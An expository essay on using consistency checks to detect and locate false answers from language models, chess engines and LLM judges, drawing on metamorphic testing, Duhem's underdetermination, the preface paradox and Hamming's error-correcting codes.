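# Locating the false answer when a model's judgements contradict each other

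## What a consistency check proves

Consistency checking is a way to find errors in a computer model's answers without an answer key. Testers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and on other programs whose individual outputs are hard to verify. Testers usually ask a model questions with known answers and count the mistakes. This does not work when nobody has compiled the correct answers, or when nobody could because the event lies in the future or the problem is beyond human ability, such as finding the exact value of a complicated chess position. A tester can still ask the model several related questions and check whether the answers can all be true. If they cannot, at least one is false.

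Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, in a technical report now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). It does not need a "test oracle", which is anything that decides whether a given output is right. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the simple example that a number and its negative have the same square. If a program returns different results for 48.37 and −48.37, we can be certain that it has gone wrong without working out the square of 48.37. The rule is quick to write and works for any number of tests, which is much of its appeal for language models, where labelling enough questions by hand is often not feasible.

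### Three answers about a bridge

An *answer* here is the model's judgement on one question, which may be a yes or no, a value such as a year, or a probability. The *ground truth* is the set of correct answers, whether or not anyone knows them. A *constraint* is a rule that the true answers to a group of related questions must satisfy. A *consistency check* tests whether the model's answers satisfy a constraint, and the tester runs it without knowing the ground truth. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research since 2019 in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency. Researchers use the word for the stability of a model's moral values, the faithfulness of a summary to its source, or freedom from logical contradiction, and only the last of these senses supports a proof of error.

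Suppose that a model answers yes to three questions about a bridge. (The bridge and its designer are invented.)

- A: The bridge opened before 1900.
- B: Ada Lind was born in 1905.
- C: Ada Lind designed the bridge before it opened.

Any two of A, B and C can be true together. If A and B are true, somebody else designed the bridge. If A and C are true, Lind was born well before 1905. If B and C are true, the bridge opened well into the twentieth century. But if all three are true, Lind designed the bridge at least five years before she was born. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the constraint rules out only the one the model gave.

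A, B and C form a *conflict*, which is a set of answers that cannot all be true, although the rest could be if any one were dropped. The second condition excludes irrelevant answers. If an answer about the colour of the railings were added, the four answers still could not all be true, but they would not form a conflict, because dropping the new answer would leave the contradiction in place. A longer list of answers may contain several conflicts, some of which share an answer.

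### Why a violation proves an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the argument a general form. Let f be the model, x₁, …, xₙ the questions, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) the model's answers and y₁, …, yₙ the true ones, which exist even if nobody knows them. A constraint links two conditions that a person can verify, a condition P on the questions and a condition Q on the answers:

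If P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) holds.

The model is consistent with this rule if Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) holds whenever P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds. For the bridge, P holds when the three questions concern the same bridge and the same woman, and the year in A is no later than the birth year in B. Q holds when the three answers are not all yes.

When P holds, the true answers yᵢ satisfy Q. If every answer of the model were correct, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for each question, the model's answers would satisfy Q too. So if they violate Q, at least one f(xᵢ) differs from yᵢ. A single violation is enough to prove this, regardless of how the model works or how capable it is. However, answers that satisfy Q may still be false.

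When the answers are numbers, the size of the disagreement also sets a minimum for the larger error. If two questions have the same true answer and the model's answers differ by d, the sizes of the two errors add up to at least d, so at least one answer is off by d/2 or more.

The weak point of the argument is the rule itself. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), a study of why such rules fail, states that a violation must come from a fault in the system, assuming that the tester defined the relation correctly. The wording of C shows how easy it is to get a definition wrong. If the model had affirmed only that Ada Lind designed the bridge, all three answers could be true, because she might have designed a 1950s reconstruction of a bridge that first opened in 1890. The words "before it opened" rule out that possibility.

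### Kinds of constraint

The most familiar constraint is *invariance*, which says that two questions with the same meaning have the same answer. If a model says yes to a question and no to a faithful paraphrase of it, exactly one answer is false. Fluri and colleagues applied this constraint to a classifier that predicts whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involves a violation. They had another model reword one fact of each case and confirmed by hand that the meaning had not changed. When the reworded fact was the one the classifier weighted most heavily, its prediction flipped in half of the cases where it had first predicted no violation.

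*Negation* requires opposite answers to opposite questions, or probabilities that sum to one. *Implication* requires a model that accepts a narrower claim to accept the broader claim that follows from it. A bridge that opened before 1900 also opened before 1950, so answering yes to the first and no to the second cannot be right on both. Both answers are wrong if the bridge opened in 1920.

*Monotonicity* covers quantities that can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower over time, and the number of people who have ever climbed Everest cannot fall. A related rule compares cases instead of dates. Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects and on altered versions of their criminal records. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but approved it on a version that was plainly worse.

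Some rules need three or more questions, as in the bridge example. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 rules from 44 earlier papers, including transitivity: if a relation holds between a first and a second item and between the second and a third, it holds between the first and the third. When a model's answers break a rule, each additional question means one more answer that could be false.

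A violation proves an error only if the rule holds without exception; otherwise it is just a hint. Fluri and colleagues kept mainly to such rules, which they call hard constraints. They describe this as choosing soundness over completeness, meaning that they find fewer errors but every violation is a real one. They concede, though, that a few of their hand-checked paraphrases may allow a second reading. Cho and colleagues used looser rules, many of the type "replacing a word with a synonym leaves the answer unchanged". They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 of their rules, and on average 18% of the tests failed. They then checked 937 of the violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real errors. In other cases the edit had changed the meaning of the text, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. A tester who relies on rules like these therefore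 has to consider that the rule, and not just the answers, may be wrong.

### The chess experiment

Chess has many hard constraints. Programs play it far better than people do, so no human can grade their evaluations of single positions, but any beginner understands the symmetries of the board. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The engine rates a position from −1 (the player to move loses) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player to move wins). The researchers ran it in a deterministic configuration, which almost rules out chance as an explanation for any differences.

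Three of their four checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. In the forced-move check, the player has only one legal move, so the evaluation should be the same before and after it, allowing for the change of side. In the recommended-move check, the engine plays the move it rates best, which should leave its evaluation almost unchanged. Position mirroring swaps the two players' set-ups. The fourth check, board transformations, rotates and reflects the whole board. This should preserve the evaluation only when there are no pawns and no castling, because only their rules depend on the board's orientation, so the researchers generated 200,000 artificial positions without either. The table shows the share of positions in which the two evaluations differed by more than each threshold.

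| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

The engine was consistent most of the time, but the exceptions were severe. Roughly 180 of the 200,000 artificial positions had a gap above 0.5, and in each of these at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.25. In the published examples, rotating or mirroring a position changed a player's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points. The rows are not strictly comparable because, for board transformations, the researchers took the largest gap among several transformed versions, so each position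 had more than one chance to fail.

More search reduced the failures, but slowly. On the recommended-move check, 11.2% of positions showed a gap above 0.25 when the engine searched a single node (one position). The share fell to 0.2% at the standard setting of 400 nodes and 0.03% at 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The decline is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each doubling of the search removes a roughly constant share of the remaining failures, about 30% to 47% on these figures. Random sampling also understates how many failures a determined tester can find. At 1,600 nodes, a genetic algorithm that bred positions for inconsistency raised the share of positions with a gap above 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%.

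The researchers also presented *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* in a forum post of the same title, where a chess player objected that Leela might not be superhuman with so little search. He largely withdrew the objection after the researchers cited strength estimates of about 3,000 Elo at 100 nodes. The proof holds either way, because it doesn't depend on how strong Leela is.

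Language models do much worse on the same kind of test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pawnless positions and the same positions turned by 180 degrees. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other on at most 10.6% of the pairs. The result needs qualifying because five of the six models ran without extended reasoning, and because the rule held only approximately for 223 of the pairs, where the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not.

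A program can give a false output without containing a bug. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) examines similar discrepancies in Stockfish, another leading engine. In one position, searching 20 half-moves ahead, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead; with the colours exchanged, it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead. From 25 half-moves on, the two evaluations agreed within the tolerance. The researchers traced most such gaps to the order in which the engine lists the legal moves, which changes when the board is mirrored and affects the result when the search stops early. They call this a feature of the search, not a bug, and they seem to be right about the code. The consistency check still proves that at least one of the two evaluations at 20 half-moves is wrong, but finding the cause requires other methods.

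### Detecting and locating

A consistency check can *detect* an error by showing that at least one answer in a set is false, but it cannot *locate* the error, which would mean showing which answer is false. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a lower chance of surviving the group stage. One of the two forecasts must be wrong, they write, "but we cannot know which one, a priori". In the bridge example, the check likewise shows that A, B and C are not all true, but gives no reason to suspect one more than the others.

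When these researchers identify the false answer, they use information that the check doesn't provide. Hu and colleagues had built their positions and knew that each side had exactly one king, so they could dismiss 818 replies in which a model rejected a rotated position, claiming that one side had more than one. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a statement followed from a short text, and then asked again with a paraphrase. GPT-4 first answered that the text left the matter open, and then that the statement did follow. The researchers accepted the first answer because they had read the text and found no evidence that the man in it was performing; he could have been playing at home. The check would have failed in the same way if GPT-4 had given the two answers in the opposite order.

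## Why a contradiction does not say which answer is false

The tie between A, B and C arises in every conflict between two or more answers, whether or not they are about bridges. The proof needs only the definition of a conflict. Let a₁, …, aₖ be the answers, and let aᵢ be any one of them.

1. The k answers cannot all be true.
2. Without aᵢ, the others could all be true, so there is a possible situation in which they are.
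3. In that situation aᵢ is false. Otherwise all k answers would be true, which contradicts step 1.
4. Steps 2 and 3 work for every member of the conflict. Each answer therefore has a possible situation in which it alone is false.
5. The consistency check excludes only the situations in which all k answers are true, so it leaves every situation from step 4 open.

The contradiction shows only that the bridge answers A, B and C are not all true, which leaves seven possible combinations of true and false. Each answer is false in four of the seven. A tester cannot conclude from the contradiction alone that C is false, because it does not rule out the cases in which only A or only B is false. The tester also cannot assume that only one answer is false, since two are false in three of the combinations and all three are false in another.

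The argument is about what is possible, not what is likely. Someone who knows that language models often credit the wrong designer may reasonably suspect C. That suspicion rests on knowledge of how models go wrong, and it would be just as reasonable without the contradiction.

### Exceptions

An answer that contradicts itself is a conflict with one member, so that answer must be false. If a model replies that a bridge opened before 1900 and was still unopened in 1920, the reply is false whatever the bridge's history. An answer that gives a probability of 130% is likewise false. But the tester knows only that the reply as a whole is false. If the bridge reply is split into two answers, one about 1900 and one about 1920, they form an ordinary conflict of two, and the contradiction does not show which is false. A conflict with several members never contains a self-contradictory answer, because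 the contradiction would remain if one of the other members were dropped.

Independent knowledge can also identify the false answer. If a parish register confirms that Ada Lind was born in 1905, B is true, so at least one of A and C is false. To show by elimination that C is false, the tester must confirm A as well. In general, elimination requires confirming k − 1 of the k answers. When only two answers conflict, confirming one is enough, which is one reason testers like paraphrases and negations. The tester can also refute C directly with a document that names another designer, in which case the contradiction only prompted the tester to check C.

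### Two lower bounds

Although the contradiction does not single out an answer, it limits how reliable the answers can be as a group. The *error probability* of an answer is the probability that it is false once the contradictions have been taken into account. Let Fᵢ be the event that aᵢ is false. At least one of the answers is false, and the probability of "at least one" is never larger than the sum of the separate probabilities:

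P(F₁) + … + P(Fₖ) ≥ P(F₁ or … or Fₖ) = 1.

When k answers conflict, their error probabilities therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/k or more. In a contradictory pair, at least one answer has an even or greater chance of being false. In the bridge example, at least one of the three answers has an error probability of a third or more, so a model that gave each a 5% chance of being wrong has to raise at least one of those figures considerably. The bound is met if A has an 80% chance of being false and B and C have 10% each, but it is also met if C has the 80% and A and B have 10% each.

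The same inequality applies to error rates over many questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines *LLM judges*, language models that grade the output of other models, and reports that different judges agreed 76% of the time. If two judges disagree on 24% of the items, and each item has one right verdict, their error rates add up to at least 24%, so at least one judge is wrong on 12% of the items or more. Both error rates could be much higher, because the judges may also give the same wrong verdict.

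A second bound is a minimum for the number of false answers. Every conflict contains at least one false answer, and if two conflicts share no answer, their false answers are different. So there are at least as many false answers as there are conflicts that share no answer. Suppose a model gives 200 answers and a tester finds 40 contradictory pairs, with no answer in more than one pair. At least 40 answers are false, so the model's accuracy is at most 80%. It could be lower, because the 120 answers outside the pairs could all be false too.

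The number of conflicts is a lower bound on the number of false answers only if no two of the conflicts share an answer. If one answer contradicts each of 40 others, there are 40 conflicts, but that answer could be the only false one. The bound can also be lower than the number of answers that must be false. Suppose a model is asked three times when the bridge opened and answers 1890, 1910 and 1930. Each pair of dates conflicts, but any two pairs share a date, so only one conflict can be counted, even though at least two of the dates are false.

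Counting the fewest changes that would remove every contradiction gives a tighter minimum. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses such a count to score judges that compare answers two at a time. The score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for a judge's verdicts to form a ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, reversing any one verdict produces a ranking, so the score is 1. If the answers have a true order of quality, at least one verdict is wrong, but it could be any of the three.

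### Suspects outside the answers

The constraint, which the argument has so far assumed, can also be wrong. The rule or the wording can be at fault, as with the reconstructed bridge, or the questions might not be about the same things. For example, there might be two women named Ada Lind, a grandmother who designed the bridge and a granddaughter born in 1905. A, B and C would then all be true as worded, and the tester would have made the mistake.

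The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem for experiments in the early twentieth century. To test a hypothesis, a physicist must derive a prediction from it together with accepted laws and theories about how the instruments work. Duhem concludes in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that if the prediction fails, at least one member of this group is wrong, but the experiment does not show which one.

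One of Duhem's cases comes from optics. F.E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He found no such bands and declared Neumann wrong. However, Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by measuring brightness by potential energy instead, so Wiener's experiment did not show which of the two assumptions was false. Duhem adds that a physicist who blames a single hypothesis is implicitly trusting all the others, and that the verdict is justified only to the extent that this trust is.

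The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how astronomers twice faced the same choice, with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's mechanics, they kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also didn't fit, astronomers again postulated a new planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit was explained only later by Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. Both contradictions had the same form, so astronomers could not have determined from the form alone which assumption to give up.

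The American philosopher W.V.O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, including logic. He thought that people usually resolve a contradiction by making as few changes as possible to their least central beliefs, but he regarded this as a practical preference that the evidence does not dictate. Some sociologists of science went further and argued that interests and politics must decide what evidence leaves open. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that they had confused a weak claim with a strong one. His objection applies here too, because other evidence may identify the false answer even when the contradiction alone does not. The bridge case is what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls *transiently* underdetermined, which means that the evidence at hand does not settle it but further evidence could, and the parish register would help.

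Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. People who test language models can be in either position, depending on the subject. They can look up a date of birth without relying on the model's other answers. When no human can grade the individual answers, as with the chess evaluations, they have to work from the contradictions between them.

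A tester can also allow for the constraint itself being wrong. If it has a probability q of being wrong, the error probabilities of the answers must sum to at least 1 − q. For a violation drawn at random from those that Cho and colleagues checked by hand, q is about 0.4, so the sum must be at least about 0.6. In a pair of answers, both could then be more likely true than false.

### The preface paradox

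If nobody can tell which answer is false, a natural response is to withdraw all of them, or one at random. Philosophers have long argued about a third option, keeping them all. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) considers an author who has researched every statement in a book, s₁ to sₙ, and believes each one. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and says in the preface, that at least one statement in the new book is false. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

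If each statement could be false while the others were true, the author's beliefs form a conflict of n + 1 members. If the author drops the admission in the preface, the book could be free of errors, and if the author drops any statement sᵢ, that statement could be the error. Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the set of them is not. This implies that the author must change some of the beliefs to have a rational set, which Makinson found "perhaps unwelcome". The author cannot tell from the paradox which ones to change.

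The philosopher Richard Foley defends keeping all the judgements even when they contradict each other. Clarke's *Preface Writers Are Consistent* describes Foley's example of ten cups, nine of which cover a pea. A player says of each cup whether there is a pea under it, winning a dollar for every correct answer and losing a dollar for every mistake. The best strategy is to say "pea" ten times, which guarantees one mistake and a profit of $8. If the player tries to avoid that mistake by saying "no pea" about one cup at random, they make $10 one time in ten and $6 otherwise, an average of $6.40. Declining to answer for one random cup is also worse, averaging $7.20.

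On the other side, Clarke distinguishes a shallow reason for requiring consistency from a deep one. The shallow reason is that inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, and the cups show that aiming for a perfect record may do more harm than good. The deep reason is that a valid argument has force because nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion. If inconsistency is sometimes acceptable, people can dismiss some valid arguments, and somebody has to explain why they may not dismiss the rest. Clarke thinks the author is not inconsistent, because the context changes between the preface and the body of the book, which changes the possibilities the author means to rule out. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* takes a middle position, on which a person may rationally hold inconsistent beliefs, but not if they know the beliefs are inconsistent. Makinson later accepted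 that inconsistent belief could be rational, and his *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) sets out criteria for when one may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs.

Whether to keep a model's conflicting answers depends largely on how many answers are in conflict and how much is lost by a mistake. Suppose a correct answer gains one unit and a false one loses L units. Keeping an answer with error probability p then produces a gain on average if p is below 1/(1 + L). With L = 1, as in Foley's game, the limit is 50%, so if A, B and C each have an error probability of one third, a user does best to keep all three. With L = 3, the limit drops to 25%, and the user should withdraw all three, even without knowing which is false. Keeping both answers in a contradictory pair is much harder to justify than keeping every claim in a long book, because the pair's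 error probabilities sum to at least 1. At equal stakes, keeping both therefore gains nothing on average.

Foley's defence also covers only answers that people use one at a time. Someone who uses A, B and C in the same argument can derive that Lind designed a bridge before she was born. Makinson likewise takes the paradox to show that combining separately acceptable conclusions into one is unreliable.

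### Alarms for LLM judges

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel has turned the reasoning about conflicts into a test for graders. The test uses only the number of times each grader gave each verdict, and checks whether any answer key would let all of them meet a required standard. If no key would, at least one grader falls below the standard.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) tried this in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, using three language models that had graded 281 answers Google's PaLM 2 gave to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large called 27 of the answers incorrect, and GPT-4 Turbo called 234 incorrect and 47 correct. To meet the standard, a grader had to be right about more than half of the answers that were really incorrect and more than half of those that were really correct.

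Let N be the unknown number of incorrect answers. Mistral Large can have recognised at most 27 of them, so it can meet the standard only if N is below 54. GPT-4 Turbo can have recognised at most 47 correct answers, so it can meet the standard only if there are fewer than 94 correct answers, which means that N is above 187. No number is both below 54 and above 187, so the two models cannot both meet the standard under any key. Which one fails depends on N:

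| Incorrect answers in the key | Mistral Large | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 53 | may pass | fails |
| 54 to 187 | fails | fails |
| 188 to 281 | fails | may pass |

The researchers did have a key, which marked 237 of the answers as incorrect. Mistral Large recognised only 26 of these (11%). GPT-4 Turbo also failed, though narrowly, recognising 21 of the 44 correct answers (48%). Even without the key, a tester who knew only that PaLM 2 had made at least 54 mistakes could have shown by simple arithmetic that Mistral Large had failed.

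The alarm misses a lot. The third grader, Claude Haiku, called 146 answers incorrect, and Mistral Large called 27 incorrect. These counts are close enough that both graders could pass under some keys, so the pair raised no alarm despite Mistral Large's 11%. Graders that agree completely never raise the alarm, even if they are all wrong, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes.

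Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extended the method to three verdicts. The material was 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader reads two chatbots' responses and prefers response a, prefers response b, or calls a tie. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was a panel of the benchmark's own authors. The panel chose a 5 times, b 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose a 4 times, b 18 times and a tie 3 times. (The paper has the two graders the other way round; a follow-up from the same year corrects this.)

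A key for 25 comparisons can divide them among the three verdicts in 351 ways, and the method checks them all. If the key had 8 a's, 9 b's and 8 ties, GPT-4 could be right on at most 3 of the 8 ties, because it called only 3 ties. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that under every division at least one grader scores 50% or less on some verdict. The follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), puts the limit lower, at about 46%.

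Both figures are inconsistent with the published counts. If GPT-4's own grades are the correct key, GPT-4 scores 100% on every verdict. The panel agreed with it on 3 of its 4 a's (75%), 10 of its 18 b's (56%) and all 3 of its ties (100%). Both graders exceed 50% on every verdict, so there should be no alarm at that standard.

The method does work on these data if the standard is more than two thirds. GPT-4 chose a only 4 times, and 4 is more than two thirds of 5 but not of 6, so GPT-4 can meet the standard only if the key has at most 5 a's. By the same reasoning, the key can have at most 14 b's, because the panel chose b 10 times, and at most 4 ties, because GPT-4 chose a tie 3 times. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so at least one grader scores two thirds or less on some verdict, whatever the key is.

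Here too, which grader falls short depends on whose grades are used as the answer key. If GPT-4's grades are correct, the panel falls short, with 56% on the b's. If the panel's grades are correct, GPT-4 falls short, with 60% on the a's and 30% on the ties. The paper also compares both graders with the majority view of other human experts. By that key, both fall short, the panel with 25% on the a's and GPT-4 with 14% on the ties. So the claim that at least one grader was below 50% is true by the experts' key, but it does not follow from the two graders' counts.

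The alarm proves only that no answer key exists under which both graders meet the standard. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that there may be no correct key. MT-Bench's human experts agree only about 80% of the time, and where the better response is a matter of taste, two graders can disagree without either being wrong. He suggests treating any proposed key as one more grader. If two LLM judges are compatible with each other but not with the key, the counts cannot show whether the judges or the people who wrote the key made the mistake.

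## How many related questions it takes to locate an error

A single contradiction does not show which answer is false, but a tester can often find out by asking extra questions about the same facts. Engineers worked out how many extra questions this takes when they faced the same problem in computers. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built two machines for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds, a US Army test site, and two or three of their 8,900 relays failed every day. The machines detected these failures but could not locate them, so calculations that ran unattended at night or over a weekend often stopped. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, showed how to add digits to a number so that a machine can find and correct a wrong digit, and the same method works for yes-or-no answers.

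### The distance between answer patterns

If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answers to n questions form a pattern of n digits. A pattern is *permitted* if all its answers could be true together. The *distance* between two patterns is the number of questions on which they differ, so 0110 and 0011 are a distance of 2 apart. For a given set of questions, d is the smallest distance between any two different permitted patterns.

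The true answers form one of the permitted patterns. If e of the model's answers are false, its pattern is at distance e from the true one. Every other permitted pattern is at distance d or more from the true one, so a model with between 1 and d − 1 false answers cannot produce a permitted pattern, and the tester always detects that something is wrong.

Locating the false answers requires a larger distance. If e answers are false, the model's pattern differs from the true pattern in e answers and from any other permitted pattern in at least d − e. When e is no more than (d − 1)/2, d − e is larger than e, so the true pattern is the nearest permitted one. The tester finds the permitted pattern nearest to the model's, and the false answers are those on which the two differ. Locating one error therefore requires d to be at least 3, and locating two requires at least 5.

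A tester cannot have the full guarantees for both locating and detecting errors at once, because a pattern with many errors may lie close to the wrong permitted pattern. According to Hamming, if any two permitted patterns differ in at least five answers (d = 5), a tester can locate up to two errors, locate one and detect up to three, or detect up to four without locating any.

Questions A, B and C about the bridge and Ada Lind have d = 1, because the constraint permits every pattern except 111. If all three statements are false and the model answers yes only to A, the check does not detect the error, because the pattern 100 is permitted.

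A question and its negation have the permitted patterns 10 and 01, so d = 2. The tester can detect any single error but cannot locate it, because 11 and 00 are each one change away from both permitted patterns. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues report an example in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2024). According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both when they asked whether an albatross is an organism and when they asked whether it is not one.

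### Four questions about two facts

Let P be "the bridge opened before 1900" and Q be "Ada Lind designed the bridge". If the tester assumes nothing about when Lind was born, any combination of truth values for P and Q is possible. Suppose the tester also asks whether both are true and whether at least one is. The permitted patterns of answers to P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q", in that order, are 0000, 1001, 0101 and 1111. The closest patterns differ on two questions, so d is still 2.

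The tester can sometimes locate a single error anyway. Suppose the model answers 0010, which means yes to "P and Q" but no to P, Q and "P or Q". Changing the third answer gives 0000, whereas reaching any other permitted pattern takes three changes. If only one answer is false, it must be the third. But if the model answers 0001, it answers yes to "P or Q" and no to the other three questions. Changing the answer about P, about Q or about "P or Q" would remove the contradiction, so any one of those three answers could be the false one.

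d describes the worst case, and a particular error may be easier to locate. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) gives an exact condition for rules that link at most two answers, such as implications. Suppose one answer is false and the rules alone do not settle that question. The nearest permitted pattern identifies the false answer if accepting that answer would force at least two others to change. If it would force only one to change, two permitted patterns are equally near, and if it would force none, there is no contradiction.

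Questions about dates can produce all three outcomes. Suppose a tester asks whether a bridge opened before 1850, before 1900 and before 1950, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the bridge opened in 1960, the true pattern is 000. A model that wrongly says yes to 1850 gives 100, and the tester can locate the error because keeping that yes would mean changing both other answers. If the bridge opened in 1920, the true pattern is 001 and the same mistake gives 101. Either the yes to 1850 or the no to 1900 could then be false. If the bridge opened in 1960 and the model wrongly says yes only to 1950, it gives 001, which is a permitted pattern, so the tester doesn't detect the error.

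### Six questions about two facts

Two more questions are enough to locate any single error about P and Q. The tester first asks whether exactly one of P and Q is true, then whether "not P" is true. The first question is particularly useful because its correct answer changes whenever the truth value of either P or Q changes alone. By contrast, the correct answer to "P and Q" changes with P only if Q is true.

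| What is true | Permitted pattern | Distance from 000111 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither P nor Q | 000001 | 2 |
| P only | 100110 | 2 |
| Q only | 010111 | 1 |
| Both P and Q | 111100 | 5 |

Any two permitted patterns differ on at least three questions, so d = 3. Suppose the bridge opened in 1910 and Lind designed it, so the true pattern is 010111, but the model gets only Q wrong and answers 000111. The tester does not know the truth but sees that this pattern is not in the table, so at least one answer is false. The tester then counts how many answers differ from each permitted pattern, as shown in the last column. The nearest, 010111, differs only in the second place, so the tester concludes that the answer to Q is false. The model's other answers imply Q, because it said that exactly one of P and Q was true and twice denied P.

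Hamming's seven-digit code uses three checks to locate an error, without comparing whole patterns. Each check covers four digits, and each digit belongs to a different combination of checks. Hamming changed the fifth digit of 0111100, which gave 0111000. The first and third checks then failed, and the second passed. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, from the third check to the first, gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the error.

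Six yes-or-no answers can form 64 patterns. Four of these are permitted, and 24 differ from a permitted pattern in one answer. The other 36 contain at least two false answers, and a tester relying on d = 3 should report them without identifying which answers are false.

### When the guarantee fails

The conclusion about Q holds only if at most one answer is false. Suppose that neither P nor Q is true, and that the model wrongly says yes to both Q and "P or Q". It answers 010101. The nearest permitted pattern is 010111, so the tester would accept the two false answers and reject the model's correct answer to "exactly one". Adding a seventh question, "not Q", raises d to 4. If the model answers it correctly, its pattern becomes 0101011. The two nearest permitted patterns are each two changes away, so the tester can see that at least two answers are false.

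If each of the six answers has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, two or more are false in about 3% of cases. At 20%, this rises to about 34%. Adding questions does not necessarily help, because each new answer can also be false. Hamming noted that if messages are long enough to contain one error on average, about 18% of them contain exactly two.

The constraints must also match how the model interpreted the questions. Some people use "or" to mean "one or the other, but not both". If P and Q are both true and the model interprets "or" this way, it answers 111000, and the tester marks the fourth answer as false even though it is correct under that interpretation. Asking whether "at least one of the two statements is true" avoids this ambiguity.

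The hardest condition to meet is that the errors are independent of each other. Suppose again that neither P nor Q is true, but the model falsely believes P and answers all six questions accordingly. It gives 100110 instead of 000001. Four of these answers are false, but they don't contradict each other because 100110 is a permitted pattern. If the model instead answers the first question correctly and the rest as before, it gives 000110. The nearest permitted pattern is 100110, so the tester rejects the correct answer about P and accepts three false ones.

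This limit also applies to classifiers built from codes. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri describe a way to recognise handwritten digits with 15 yes-or-no classifiers. Each digit has its own pattern of 15 answers, and the program chooses the digit whose pattern is nearest to the answers it gets. Any two patterns differ in at least seven places (d = 7), so the program still chooses correctly when any three answers are wrong. Dietterich and Bakiri warn that the method would fail if the classifiers' errors were not somewhat independent.

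Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) put this into a formula in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*. They modelled the errors as random noise and measured how much worse such a classifier does than the best possible one. If the noise is independent, an upper limit on this extra error shrinks exponentially as d grows. If the noise affects a whole category at once, the "effective distance", which allows for the shared noise, stops growing, and no choice of questions removes the extra error. A false belief about P has a similar effect on an audit, because it shifts every answer that depends on P.

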